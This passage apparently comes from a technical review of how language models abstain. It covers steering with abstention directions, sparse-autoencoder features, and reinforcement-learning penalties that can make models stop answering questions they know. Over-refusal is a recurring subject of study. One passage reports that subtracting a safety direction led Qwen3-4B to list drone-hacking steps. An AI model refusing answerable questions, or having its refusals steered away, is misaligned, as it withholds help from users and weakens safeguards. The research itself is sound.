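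Steering replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α is the strength. With α = 2, the activations (2, 3) become (3.2, 1.4) and the score rises to 0.8, so the later layers receive activations more like those for an unanswerable question. A negative α shifts the activations in the opposite direction.

Researchers can also find a direction with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and it is active on an input when its vector has a nonzero weight in the sum. Hasanov and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. Researchers look for a feature that is active on unanswerable questions and mostly inactive on answerable ones, and use its vector as v.

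Both methods pick up anything that distinguishes the two sets of questions, whether or not it relates to answerability. If the unanswerable questions come from one dataset and the answerable ones from another, v will partly encode differences in topic and style. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen3-1.7B, the plain difference in averages also encoded the subject of the questions and how recent the events were. Nearly all the model's refusals opened with the same words about a knowledge cutoff in 2023, so a classifier trained to separate refusals from wrong answers was detecting that the model was about to write those words.

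Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduce the problem by building pairs of questions that differ in one slot. For example, they replace the title in "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with an invented one, "Starlight Reverie". To make an ambiguous question, they delete the year from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, since several films share the name. Subtracting the averages then cancels most of what the paired questions have in common.

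### From familiar names to a default refusal

Earlier work had found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar mechanism behind "I don't know". They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found one feature that was active on known names of all four kinds and another that was active on unknown ones. The first responds to "Michael Jordan" and the second to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

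They then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-weight model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity vector raised refusals to almost 100%. Adding the known-entity vector made the model invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player, though it had declined to answer without steering. The autoencoder had learned its features from the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

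In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a mechanism of this kind in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question concerns a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this group and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the group stays active and the model apologizes instead. The model can hallucinate when the name is familiar but it doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write, and the known-entity features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer.

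These results show that researchers can change abstention by changing certain features, but not that the model normally relies on those features. Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activation vector they were adding to. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the same two features at values that occur naturally. In one test, they recorded the unknown-entity feature's value on a question about, for example, an unknown film, and copied it into the model's processing of a matched question about a known one. If the model relied on the feature to decide whether to answer, it should have started to decline. The copied value produced only a small fraction of the difference in abstention between known and unknown entities. Abstention rose substantially only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range.

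Che and Li also tested directions built from differences in averages, and the results varied between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the "unknown" value into a question about a known entity had a strong effect on abstention, but copying the "known" value into a question about an unknown entity had little, presumably because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, removing the signal had more effect than installing it. These results support the claim that the model has an internal signal, at least in Llama, but neither published feature amounts to that signal by itself. A large α works partly by putting the model into states that it would not reach on its own.

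*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a result more favorable to steering. It derives a direction for Gemma 3 27B by contrasting questions where the model was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining with questions where that margin was low. Steering from the low end to the high end cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, raised the model's confidence in its answers and lowered its confidence in abstaining. The evidence is somewhat circular because the margin already includes the model's confidence in abstaining, so a direction built from it would be expected to change how often the model abstains.

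### How far steering moves abstention

Lavi and colleagues tested their direction both as a detector, which only reads the activations, and as a steering vector, which changes them. The detector marks a question as unanswerable if its score exceeds a threshold. On the datasets used to build the direction, the detector's F1 averaged about 83%, against about 87% for a classifier trained on the full activations. On datasets not used to build either one, detection of unanswerable questions fell by 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction. The best threshold varied between datasets, so a deployer would need some labelled examples to set it.

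The detector was weaker on other types of unanswerable question. With the threshold reset for each dataset, F1 was 71–79% on questions that are subjective or have no agreed answer, and 59–62% on questions with a false premise.

As a steering vector, the direction strongly affected abstention but was unselective. At α = 2, averaged across datasets, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. In an even mix of the two, only 50.4% of their abstentions would be correct, barely better than abstaining at random. At α = −2, they abstained on 19.4% of the unanswerable questions and 2.0% of the answerable ones. They answered most of the questions they should have declined, but about nine in ten of their remaining abstentions would be correct in the same mix. As α increased from −2 to 2, abstention rose sharply on both kinds of question in every dataset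 and both models.

How Lavi and colleagues chose the direction may have contributed to this. They kept the candidate that most increased "unanswerable" replies on average over a validation set, half of which was answerable. That rule favors a vector that makes the model decline everything over one that makes it decline only the unanswerable questions. A rule that subtracted the increase in "unanswerable" replies to answerable questions might have picked a different layer or token.

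Itai and colleagues measured the same two rates on Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode. They built one direction each for ambiguous questions, questions about invented entities and harmful requests, using 64 pairs per direction. They steered the model at every layer on 128 new pairs of each type, generated three replies to each prompt and had a larger model judge whether each reply was an abstention. The main results use a steering strength of 16. At 32, more than 10% of the replies in some settings broke down into repeated tokens or similar failures.

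In some of the middle layers, adding a direction raised abstention on ambiguous questions and questions about invented entities, and also on the answerable questions of all three types. Subtracting a direction lowered abstention on questions of all three types that the model should decline. Random vectors of the same length had no systematic effect, so the changes depend on the particular direction, not just on disturbing the model.

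Itai and colleagues also built directions in the usual way, from two unrelated datasets. These had consistently smaller effects than the directions from matched pairs, but the effects compared include the unwanted rise in abstention on answerable questions. The cleaner data therefore produced a stronger vector, but not necessarily a more selective one. The comparison also favors the matched pairs because the test questions came from the same construction process.

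Steering can lead a model to ask for clarification instead of simply refusing to answer. When asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model confidently and wrongly answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, the model noted in its reasoning that there had been several pieces of legislation, and it asked the user which bill they meant. Software that withholds doubtful answers would have given the user nothing to act on. Subtraction had the reverse effect. The unsteered model correctly said that the Eco Tough-Guys weren't a recognized baseball team, but after subtraction it gave an exact date for their last no-hitter.

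### Side effects on other kinds of refusal

Itai and colleagues found that steering with a direction built for one kind of abstention often changes the others. In one example, they asked who played a character that isn't in the film *When We First Met*. The model's answer expressed uncertainty without steering, but named an invented actress after they subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests.

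The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap, with 1 meaning they point the same way and 0 meaning they are at right angles. For the most effective directions in Qwen3-4B, it was 0.19 between invented entities and harmful requests, 0.16 between ambiguity and invented entities, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. The cosine with a random vector is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so these overlaps are larger than chance, but the directions are still mostly distinct. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, report a closer relationship in the models they studied, where refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety shared a dominant direction and separated sharply only in the final layers.

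A deployer whose model declines too many easy questions could try subtracting an abstention direction, but Itai and colleagues warn that this may also weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests. When steered along the safety direction with a negative strength, Qwen3-4B went from refusing to help hack drones to listing steps for doing it.

Steering strength doesn't carry over from one model to another, either. *TRAPSBench* (2026) steered three families of models that take images and text. In its standard test setting, adding the direction made LLaVA abstain on at least half of the control questions, which it should have answered, and Gemma on 17–20%, while Qwen abstained on at most 1%. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention in all three.

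### One vector for every question

The main objection to steering is that it adds the same vector for every question. In the two-number example, adding αv raises every question's score, including that of (2, 3), by exactly α. The scores stay in the same order, so steering at that layer amounts to lowering the threshold for abstaining. It can't help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones any better than the direction already does, unless the later layers respond differently to the two.

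Several experiments fit this account. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) tested a steering direction on a social bias benchmark that offers "unknown" as an option. "Unknown" is the right answer to the ambiguous questions, while the other questions include context that settles the answer. Steering switched the model to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous questions and 20.8% of the settled ones. On questions about religion, the figures were 79.6% and 83.2%, and the model's accuracy on the settled questions fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. The bias score improved mainly because the model chose "unknown" more often.

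Choosing a different direction may not help much. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests, requests the model can't carry out and several kinds of harmful request. The directions pointed different ways, but steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased the refusal.

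How much steering lowers accuracy depends on the layer. Hasanov and colleagues steered LLaVA on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, some of them unanswerable from the image. With a direction taken straight from the activations at layer 16, the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% without steering to 22.1% at a strength of 1 and 1.6% at a strength of 3. At layer 24, a strength of 3 left it at 33.1%. Uniform steering can therefore preserve most of the model's accuracy, but only if someone has tuned the layer and strength on questions like those users will ask.

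### Steering only where the signal is strong

One reply to the objection is to make the strength depend on the question. Hasanov and colleagues multiply the vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's own abstention signal:

h + g·αv, where g = σ((u − τ)/T)

Here u is the average activity of a few abstention features at the last token of the prompt, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 when its input is zero. τ is halfway between the average u on questions the model should decline and the average on those it should answer, and T is a quarter of the gap between the two averages. A typical question the model should decline then gets g = σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and a typical question it should answer gets σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. In LLaVA's layer 24, the feature that best separated the two kinds of question averaged 19.87 on one and 4.53 on the other. If the gate used this feature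 alone, a reading of 12.2, the midpoint, would get half the vector.

To find the features, Hasanov and colleagues started from 5,000 answerable questions about images and made 20,000 unanswerable ones, for instance by pairing a question with the wrong image or removing the right option. They kept only the questions that the unsteered model handled correctly, and used these to choose three features associated with abstaining and three associated with answering. The steering vector adds the abstention features' vectors and subtracts the other three.

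The table gives results on UNK-VQA. The harmonic mean is an average that is high only if accuracy is high on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how many points each method gains on unanswerable questions for each point it loses on answerable ones.

| Method | Right on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Harmonic mean | Points gained per point lost |
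|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 | |
| Prompt telling the model to abstain if unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 | 1.9 |
| Withholding answers by P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 | 2.2 |
| Uniform bonus for the "Unanswerable" option | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 | 1.6 |
| Steering with a direction from raw activations | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 | 2.7 |
| Gated steering with features | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 | 2.9 |

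Gated steering lowers accuracy by 6 points on answerable questions and raises it by 17 on unanswerable ones. An ungraded instruction in the prompt can work very badly. Here it led the model to abstain on nearly everything, and adding steering to the prompt lowered accuracy on answerable questions further, to 4.0%.

The differences between the better methods are small. The 95% confidence intervals for the harmonic mean overlap, at 38.0 to 39.5 for gated steering and 36.9 to 38.8 for P(True). The bonus for the "Unanswerable" option uses no internal signal and only adds a fixed amount to that option's score before the model picks one. With twice the bonus shown in the table, its harmonic mean was 38.0, within a point of gated steering. That larger bonus does well on the test questions themselves, so the figure may slightly overstate how well the method works.

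It is unclear how much the gate contributes. Hasanov and colleagues removed other components one at a time and found, for example, that replacing the chosen features with random ones eliminated almost all the gain, but they didn't report the same comparison with the gate switched off. The evidence for the gate is indirect. Their search over settings on validation data included the option of turning the gate off, and the selected settings kept it on for both LLaVA benchmarks and for a text model.

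A gate that could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions would make steering largely unnecessary, because software could withhold the answer whenever u was high, as a probe does. If the gate reads the signal poorly, it will apply the vector to the wrong questions. Gated steering is better than a probe mainly when the steered reply is more useful than a withheld answer, as with the question about the Pledge of Allegiance. Multiple-choice tests like UNK-VQA can't measure that advantage, because abstaining on them only means picking an option.

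A second benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question about an image with a version that can't be answered, and a model scores only if it gets both right. Averaged over the benchmark's three parts, the unsteered model scored 38.4%, gated steering 44.4%, the abstention prompt 46.8%, and withholding answers by log-probability 48.1%. Combining steering with the prompt gave the best result, 49.2%, although the same combination had failed on UNK-VQA.

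Gated steering was the best single method where the question didn't fit the image, with 57.6% against 54.7% for log-probability. It did worst where the image and question were fine but the right option was missing, with 30.2% against 41.3%. In that case the model may well work out the answer and detect no problem until it compares the answer with the options. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point in each part.

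Hasanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They took features for Qwen3.5-2B from a set of maths problems, half of them made unanswerable, and tested them on parts of AbstentionBench. On three sets of maths problems, steering raised the average harmonic mean from 71.1 to 77.6, compared with 76.1 for the best method of withholding answers. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 2 points, while correct abstentions rose from 71.0% to 88.2%. On MuSiQue, where questions need facts from several passages, steering worsened the balance between accuracy and abstention. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that a feature read at the end of the prompt can detect a flaw already visible there, but not a gap that becomes apparent only when the model works through the passages.

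Most of these tests use questions with a deliberate flaw, and questions of the birthday type get less attention. Ferrando and colleagues came closest to testing the birthday type when they looked for features that predict whether Gemma's answer will be wrong, excluding questions it declined. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance and similar to the 0.69 that RLCR's stated confidence reached on HotpotQA. Any gate built on this feature would still miss many wrong answers.

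## Whether error penalties teach a model its limits or teach it to stop answering

A model trained with an error penalty of λ should learn to answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ) and to abstain otherwise. It would then abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong. Che and colleagues argue that the same reward can instead push a model towards refusing everything, including questions it would almost always get right.

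To tell whether error penalties taught a model its limits or taught it to stop answering, researchers can check whether it still answers the questions it can answer. Both explanations predict that abstention rises during training, so a rising abstention rate doesn't distinguish them. Total refusal at the end of a run doesn't either if the model was so weak that any answer lost points.

### How the push towards answering fades

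Che and colleagues describe the decision to answer as a gate. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which is near 1 when v is large and near 0 when v is very negative. If an answer earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ points on average, the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of that reward, σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

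Developers usually add a second force to keep the model close to where it started. They measure how far its probabilities have moved with a formula called the KL divergence, multiply the result by a small number β, and subtract it from the reward. For the gate, this "KL anchor" pulls v back towards its starting value v₀. The combined force on v is

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor σ′(v) multiplies both the reward and the anchor, and it shrinks to zero as the model stops answering. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time and the error penalty λ is 4.5. The threshold for answering is then 82%, and an answer earns 0.45 points on average. The model initially answered 88% of the time, and β is 0.01.

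| Probability of answering | σ′(v) | Push towards answering from the reward | Push towards answering from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 0.000011 |

The bracket in the formula grows as the model moves away from its starting point, but the factor outside it shrinks much faster. When the model answers a question in only 0.01% of attempts, both pushes are hundreds of times weaker than at 10%, and training almost never has a correct answer to reward.

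The KL penalty that anchors a model to its starting behavior stays small even if the model stops answering entirely. For a model that initially answered 88% of the time, never answering gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.12. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β, so the penalty is at most 0.11 points per question. Swapping the two sets of probabilities in the KL formula would make the penalty for never answering infinite and keep the answer rate above a floor, but standard training uses the version with the finite penalty.

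### Why hard questions silence easy ones

In the table, the reward always favors answering, so something else has to close the gate on that question. Che and colleagues show how this can happen under three conditions, and in the class of models they analyze, removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- answering every question loses points on average;
- all questions share a bounded readout, meaning that each gate is a common level plus a limited adjustment for what the model's internal signal indicates about that question;
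- abstaining is an action the model takes in place of answering.

Suppose a model gets half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. At λ = 4.5, an answer earns an average of 0.45 points on the easy half and loses 3.4 on the hard half, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. If every question had its own gate, training would open the easy gates and close the hard ones, and the model would follow Chow's rule almost exactly. With a shared readout, the hard questions push the common level down more than seven times as hard as the easy ones push it up. The easy gates close too, and σ′(v) is soon close to zero for both easy and hard questions.

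Che and colleagues simulated this mix. A model with a strong internal signal could have earned about 0.2 points per question by answering 47% of them, but after training with the penalty, it answered none. At λ = 1, the same mix did not make the model stop answering, because a model that is right 55% of the time gains points by answering everything.

Whether a developer meets the condition on average score depends on the model, the penalty and the questions. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of about 36 frontier models scored below zero in 2025 on AA-Omniscience, which deducted one point for each error. By autumn 2026 the leading models had net scores of around 50 on a harder version of that test, so their developers would meet the condition mainly with higher penalties or harder questions.

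### A reward curve that looks like progress

When the probability of answering, p, is small, σ′(v) is approximately p. On questions where an answer loses |m| points on average, p then falls at a rate of |m|p², so p ≈ 1/(|m|t) after training time t. The mean reward on these questions is −|m|p, or about −1/t, regardless of the average loss per answer. It is about −0.01 at t = 100 and −0.001 at t = 1,000.

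Che and colleagues prove that the mean reward follows the same law, up to logarithmic factors, in their full model with shared gates and an anchor. Varying the anchor's strength β a hundredfold changed the time at which the reward reached zero by only 3.2%.

A model that never answers scores zero, so as the model stops answering, its reward rises smoothly and levels off just below zero. A developer who watches only the reward could think the model is learning to avoid mistakes. In the simulated mix, a selective model would have earned a positive reward, so the two outcomes are easy to tell apart if the developer also logs coverage. Abstention is also hard to undo, because a model that rarely answers gets little training in answering better. In theory it can start answering again, but this can take an extremely long time.

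### How GRPO erases the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem. Its division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty when a group has no right answer, and this can move the answering threshold. Suppose a group of four responses contains one wrong answer and three abstentions. The rewards are −λ, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is −λ/4 and the standard deviation is 0.433λ. The wrong answer's advantage is

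(−λ + λ/4) / 0.433λ = −1.73,

and λ has cancelled out. If the answer had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73. A model that answers rarely and is right with probability q therefore gets an average push of 1.73 × (2q − 1) towards answering, which is positive whenever q is above 50%. The developer may have set λ = 4.5 to get a threshold of 82%, but in these sparse groups the threshold is 50% for every λ.

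The penalty still affects training when the model answers often, because right and wrong answers then appear in the same group as abstentions. On a question with q = 70% and λ = 4.5, GRPO makes abstaining more likely if the model often answers, and answering more likely if it almost never does. Che and colleagues show that these effects balance when the probability of answering is roughly one over the group size, so how often the model answers such a question depends mainly on how many responses the developer samples.

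Some training software discards groups in which every response earned the same reward and samples new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update per sampled response unchanged, so it doesn't prevent the collapse. But at λ = 1, losing the penalty does no harm because the intended threshold is already 50%.

### Tests on two language models

Che and colleagues first trained only a small gate, with four adjustable numbers, on top of a frozen language model. Below a certain point, the size of the penalty no longer affected GRPO's training signal, which was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. That point should shift by a factor of 4 when the group grows from 64 to 256 responses, and it shifted by 3.79.

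They then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, mixing ones it usually got right with ones it usually got wrong so that answering everything would lose points. They restricted the model's first token to either answering or refusing, so they could read its probability of answering directly. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the result couldn't be due to the penalty being lost, as it is in GRPO.

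On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps and was at most 0.002% by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. Three runs with different random seeds gave the same result.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor. The median probability of answering stayed at 100%, which is good evidence that losses on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient measured zero and the anchor's gradient was below 0.0000000002. At the same step, the control's reward gradient was 108.

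The larger Qwen2.5-7B was already cautious and answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain. By step 10 it had collapsed to answering about once in 10,000 attempts, and it stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it began to answer again, and its median probability returned to 100%, but the mean recovered only to 65%. The theory predicts such a late escape, but Che and colleagues ran the larger model with only one seed, so the timing could easily differ in another run.

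### Runs that kept answering

The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models. Che and colleagues extend it from a simple gate to whole replies only for a model that has separate weights for answers and refusals, whereas a transformer uses the same weights for both. Their live tests partly address this limitation, but only for a model that must choose between answering and refusing with its first token. In most of the other studies, the model reasons first and can abstain at the end, so its decision can draw on everything it has written. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this kind of refusal.

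In Mohamadi and colleagues' Reinforced Hesitation experiments, the puzzle model trained with an error penalty of λ = 10 spiked to 97% abstention but had recovered by step 300, far sooner than the 7B model. On competition maths, even their model trained without a penalty would lose a quarter of a point per question if scored at λ = 10, yet the model trained at λ = 10 still answered 66% of the problems. So a model doesn't always learn to refuse everything when answering everything would lose points. A large enough penalty can still cause total refusal, though, since the puzzle model trained at λ = 20 never recovered.

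Results with GRPO vary more. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0.5 or more, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on every maths problem by the end of training. Gao and colleagues saw the same on Natural Questions with the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1 when they updated the model on 64 questions at a time. With 128 or 256 questions at a time, accuracy dropped early but the model didn't stop answering. The table lists these runs with others from earlier sections, ordered by how often the model was right before training.

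| Training run | Right before training | λ | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Llama on maths | 19% | 1 | 100% of training replies |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama on Natural Questions | 39% | 1 | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite on medical questions | 47% | 1.9 | 100% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama on CRAG with web pages | 49% | 1 | 24% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA | 60% | 3 | 27% |
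| Jha and colleagues, Qwen on medical questions | 68% | 1.9 | 41% |

The models that abstained least were those that initially answered about half or more of the questions correctly, even where the penalty called for a higher threshold. At λ = 3, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions, although answering all of them would have lost it 0.6 points per question. An effective threshold near 50% would explain this. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, and the penalty sometimes matters in GRPO. For example, Granite's abstentions rose steeply between λ = 0.6 and λ = 1.

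Zhang and colleagues also varied the penalty directly by retraining Qwen2.5-7B several times with TruthRL's reward, changing only the reward for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, a model should abstain only when it is less than 5% sure, but coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further, up to 0, changed coverage little and not always in the expected direction. On TriviaQA, coverage was between 73% and 74% for rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, although the intended threshold rose from 25% to 75%.

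These models hadn't collapsed, and their abstentions weren't random, since the original model had wrongly answered most of the questions they declined. But the reward didn't determine their threshold for abstaining. The evidence that GRPO loses the penalty is therefore broader than the evidence that models generally drift toward not answering.

The mix of training questions can also lead a model to almost never abstain. When Gao and colleagues applied their method only to questions that Llama got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

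### Rewards that change as the model changes

If a fixed reward for abstaining is too high for a weak model and too low for a strong one, a natural remedy is to adjust it during training. Zeng and colleagues do this in UCPO by separating abstentions from answers within each group. They compute the advantages of right and wrong answers from those answers alone, so abstentions can't affect them. Each abstention then gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

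γ = [W/(U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R/(R + W)] × U,

where R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The left-hand term rewards abstaining when errors are common, and the right-hand term discourages it when the model abstains a lot on questions it often gets right.

In a group of eight with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42. A right answer's advantage is 1.41, and an abstention gets γ times that, or +0.59. If the group has one right answer, one wrong one and six abstentions, γ is 0.04 − 0.38 = −0.34, so an abstention has a negative advantage. The fixed ternary reward at λ = 1 would give those six abstentions an advantage of exactly zero. UCPO therefore discourages abstention as the model abstains more often, which the fixed reward doesn't do.

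In Zeng and colleagues' tests, UCPO kept Llama-3.1-8B from refusing every question but did not teach it to answer only when it was likely to be right. The model abstained on 39% of maths problems and 47% of general multiple-choice questions, compared with about 80% of both without the adjustable factor γ. Only about 28% of its answers to the maths problems were right, up from 19% before training. At λ = 1 it would lose roughly 26 points per 100 maths problems, compared with 62 before training and zero if it abstained on all of them.

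UCPO also discards every group that lacks either a right or a wrong answer. This keeps training stable, but it excludes the questions the model always gets wrong, which are the ones it most needs to decline. Zhang and colleagues retrained UCPO on three models and three sets of questions. It answered between 15% and 74% of the questions, and fewer than TruthRL in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions were the two Qwen models on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. There UCPO answered about twice as many questions as TruthRL, possibly because its training had excluded the questions those models always got wrong.

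*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward and GRPO's usual calculation, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers that are right. In a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p is 1/6, and each abstention's advantage rises from +0.71 to +1.37. With five right answers and one wrong one, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

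They make the adjustment after dividing by the standard deviation because changing the reward itself also shifted the group's mean, which weakened the credit for right answers on hard questions. With that change, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the plain ternary reward.

TIAR strengthens the incentives already in the ternary reward and doesn't take into account how often the model abstains. It speeds up the move to abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong, so if learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model abstain on easy ones, TIAR could worsen the problem. Pan and colleagues didn't test this. They trained for 20 steps on 656 questions with one random seed, and training with the plain ternary reward didn't collapse in that setting either. TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the ternary reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, and its average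 accuracy was almost identical (72.6% against 72.7%). Applying the adjustment at 0.3 of full strength gave worse results than either leaving it out or using it in full, which suggests chance variation between runs is large.

Neither method can revive a model that already refuses everything. If all eight responses are abstentions, UCPO discards the group and TIAR adds nothing.

### Taking abstention out of training

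Che and colleagues propose removing abstention, the action that causes the problem, from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c. Its reward combines α points for a right answer with the Brier score of the reported confidence, and software applies the threshold only when the model is in use. The slope of the Brier score is 2(q − c), where q is the true probability that the answer is right. This slope stays positive at c = 0 whenever q is above zero, so training raises even a report of zero towards q.

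They show that α must be greater than 1, and use 2 in their tests. At α = 1, the balance in RLCR, the model has no incentive to improve on questions it never gets right. The slope of the confidence score also has to be nonzero everywhere. When they made the score constant below the deployment threshold in a simulation, the reported confidences drifted to the threshold and the results got worse.

On the mixture that had led the 1.5B model to stop answering, this reward raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, with similar results in three runs. The single 7B run finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In these tests, a small classifier computed the confidence from the model's activations, so Che and colleagues haven't shown that a model can learn to state its own confidence reliably. The classifier also limited the smaller model's results. At the start, it put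 only 47% of one group of questions above the threshold, although the model answered more than 90% of that group correctly.

On competition maths, by contrast, Mohamadi and colleagues' ternary models beat an RLCR-style model at every penalty above zero. The penalties hadn't made any of those models stop answering, but the models were small and already got nearly nine in ten problems right before training. On this evidence, a developer whose model fails most of its training questions has good reason to train it to report its confidence, while one whose model already gets most of them right may do better with the penalty.

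## What abstention training costs in answered questions

Even when a model trained with an error penalty doesn't refuse every question, most of the drop in its hallucination rate can come from answering fewer questions. Wei and colleagues argue that TruthRL's extra abstentions come from better recognition of what the model doesn't know, rather than from excessive caution. Their results without web pages allow a first check of that claim. They trained each model on CRAG and averaged its results over CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table adds coverage and risk, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

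| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original, told to abstain if unsure | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 63.3% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 51.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original, told to abstain if unsure | 22.7% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 73.0% |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 21.1% | 53.6% |
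| | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 99.2% | 71.2% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.5% | 41.0% |

TruthRL cut Llama's coverage from 85.2% to 51.5%, but correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0% of all questions. If the original model had abstained at random to reach the same coverage, about 19% would have been correct. R-Tuning cut coverage almost as far, and Llama got 19.9% correct, which is what random abstention would have given, so its risk was no lower than the original model's.

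R-Tuning did even worse on GSM8K word problems. Llama had solved 83.0% of them before training, but afterward it abstained on 91.3%, got 2.4% right and 6.4% wrong. R-Tuning had the lowest hallucination rate of the five methods compared, but nearly three-quarters of the answers Llama gave were wrong.

TruthRL lowered Qwen's rate of right answers by about 4 points and its rate of wrong answers by 48 points. The drop in right answers is larger, at 5.7 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen, if we compare TruthRL with the same training under a binary reward, which developers might otherwise have used.

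These risks are ratios of averages, which slightly overstates TruthRL's improvement. The trained Llama abstained most on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, so MuSiQue's many errors count for less in the total. If we calculate risk on each set and then average the four, Llama's risk falls from 63% to 43%, instead of from 62% to 40%.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with a different reward, which also scores an expression of uncertainty above a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from at most 22 to about 18, and wrong answers fell from nearly 78 to about 27.

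Beating random abstention is weak evidence that the training helped, though, because the original model might have done as well by withholding its least confident answers. Comparisons between released models have a similar problem. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. These figures can't show which model is better at identifying the answers it would get wrong, because the two weren't compared at the same abstention rate.

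### Splitting risk into two abilities

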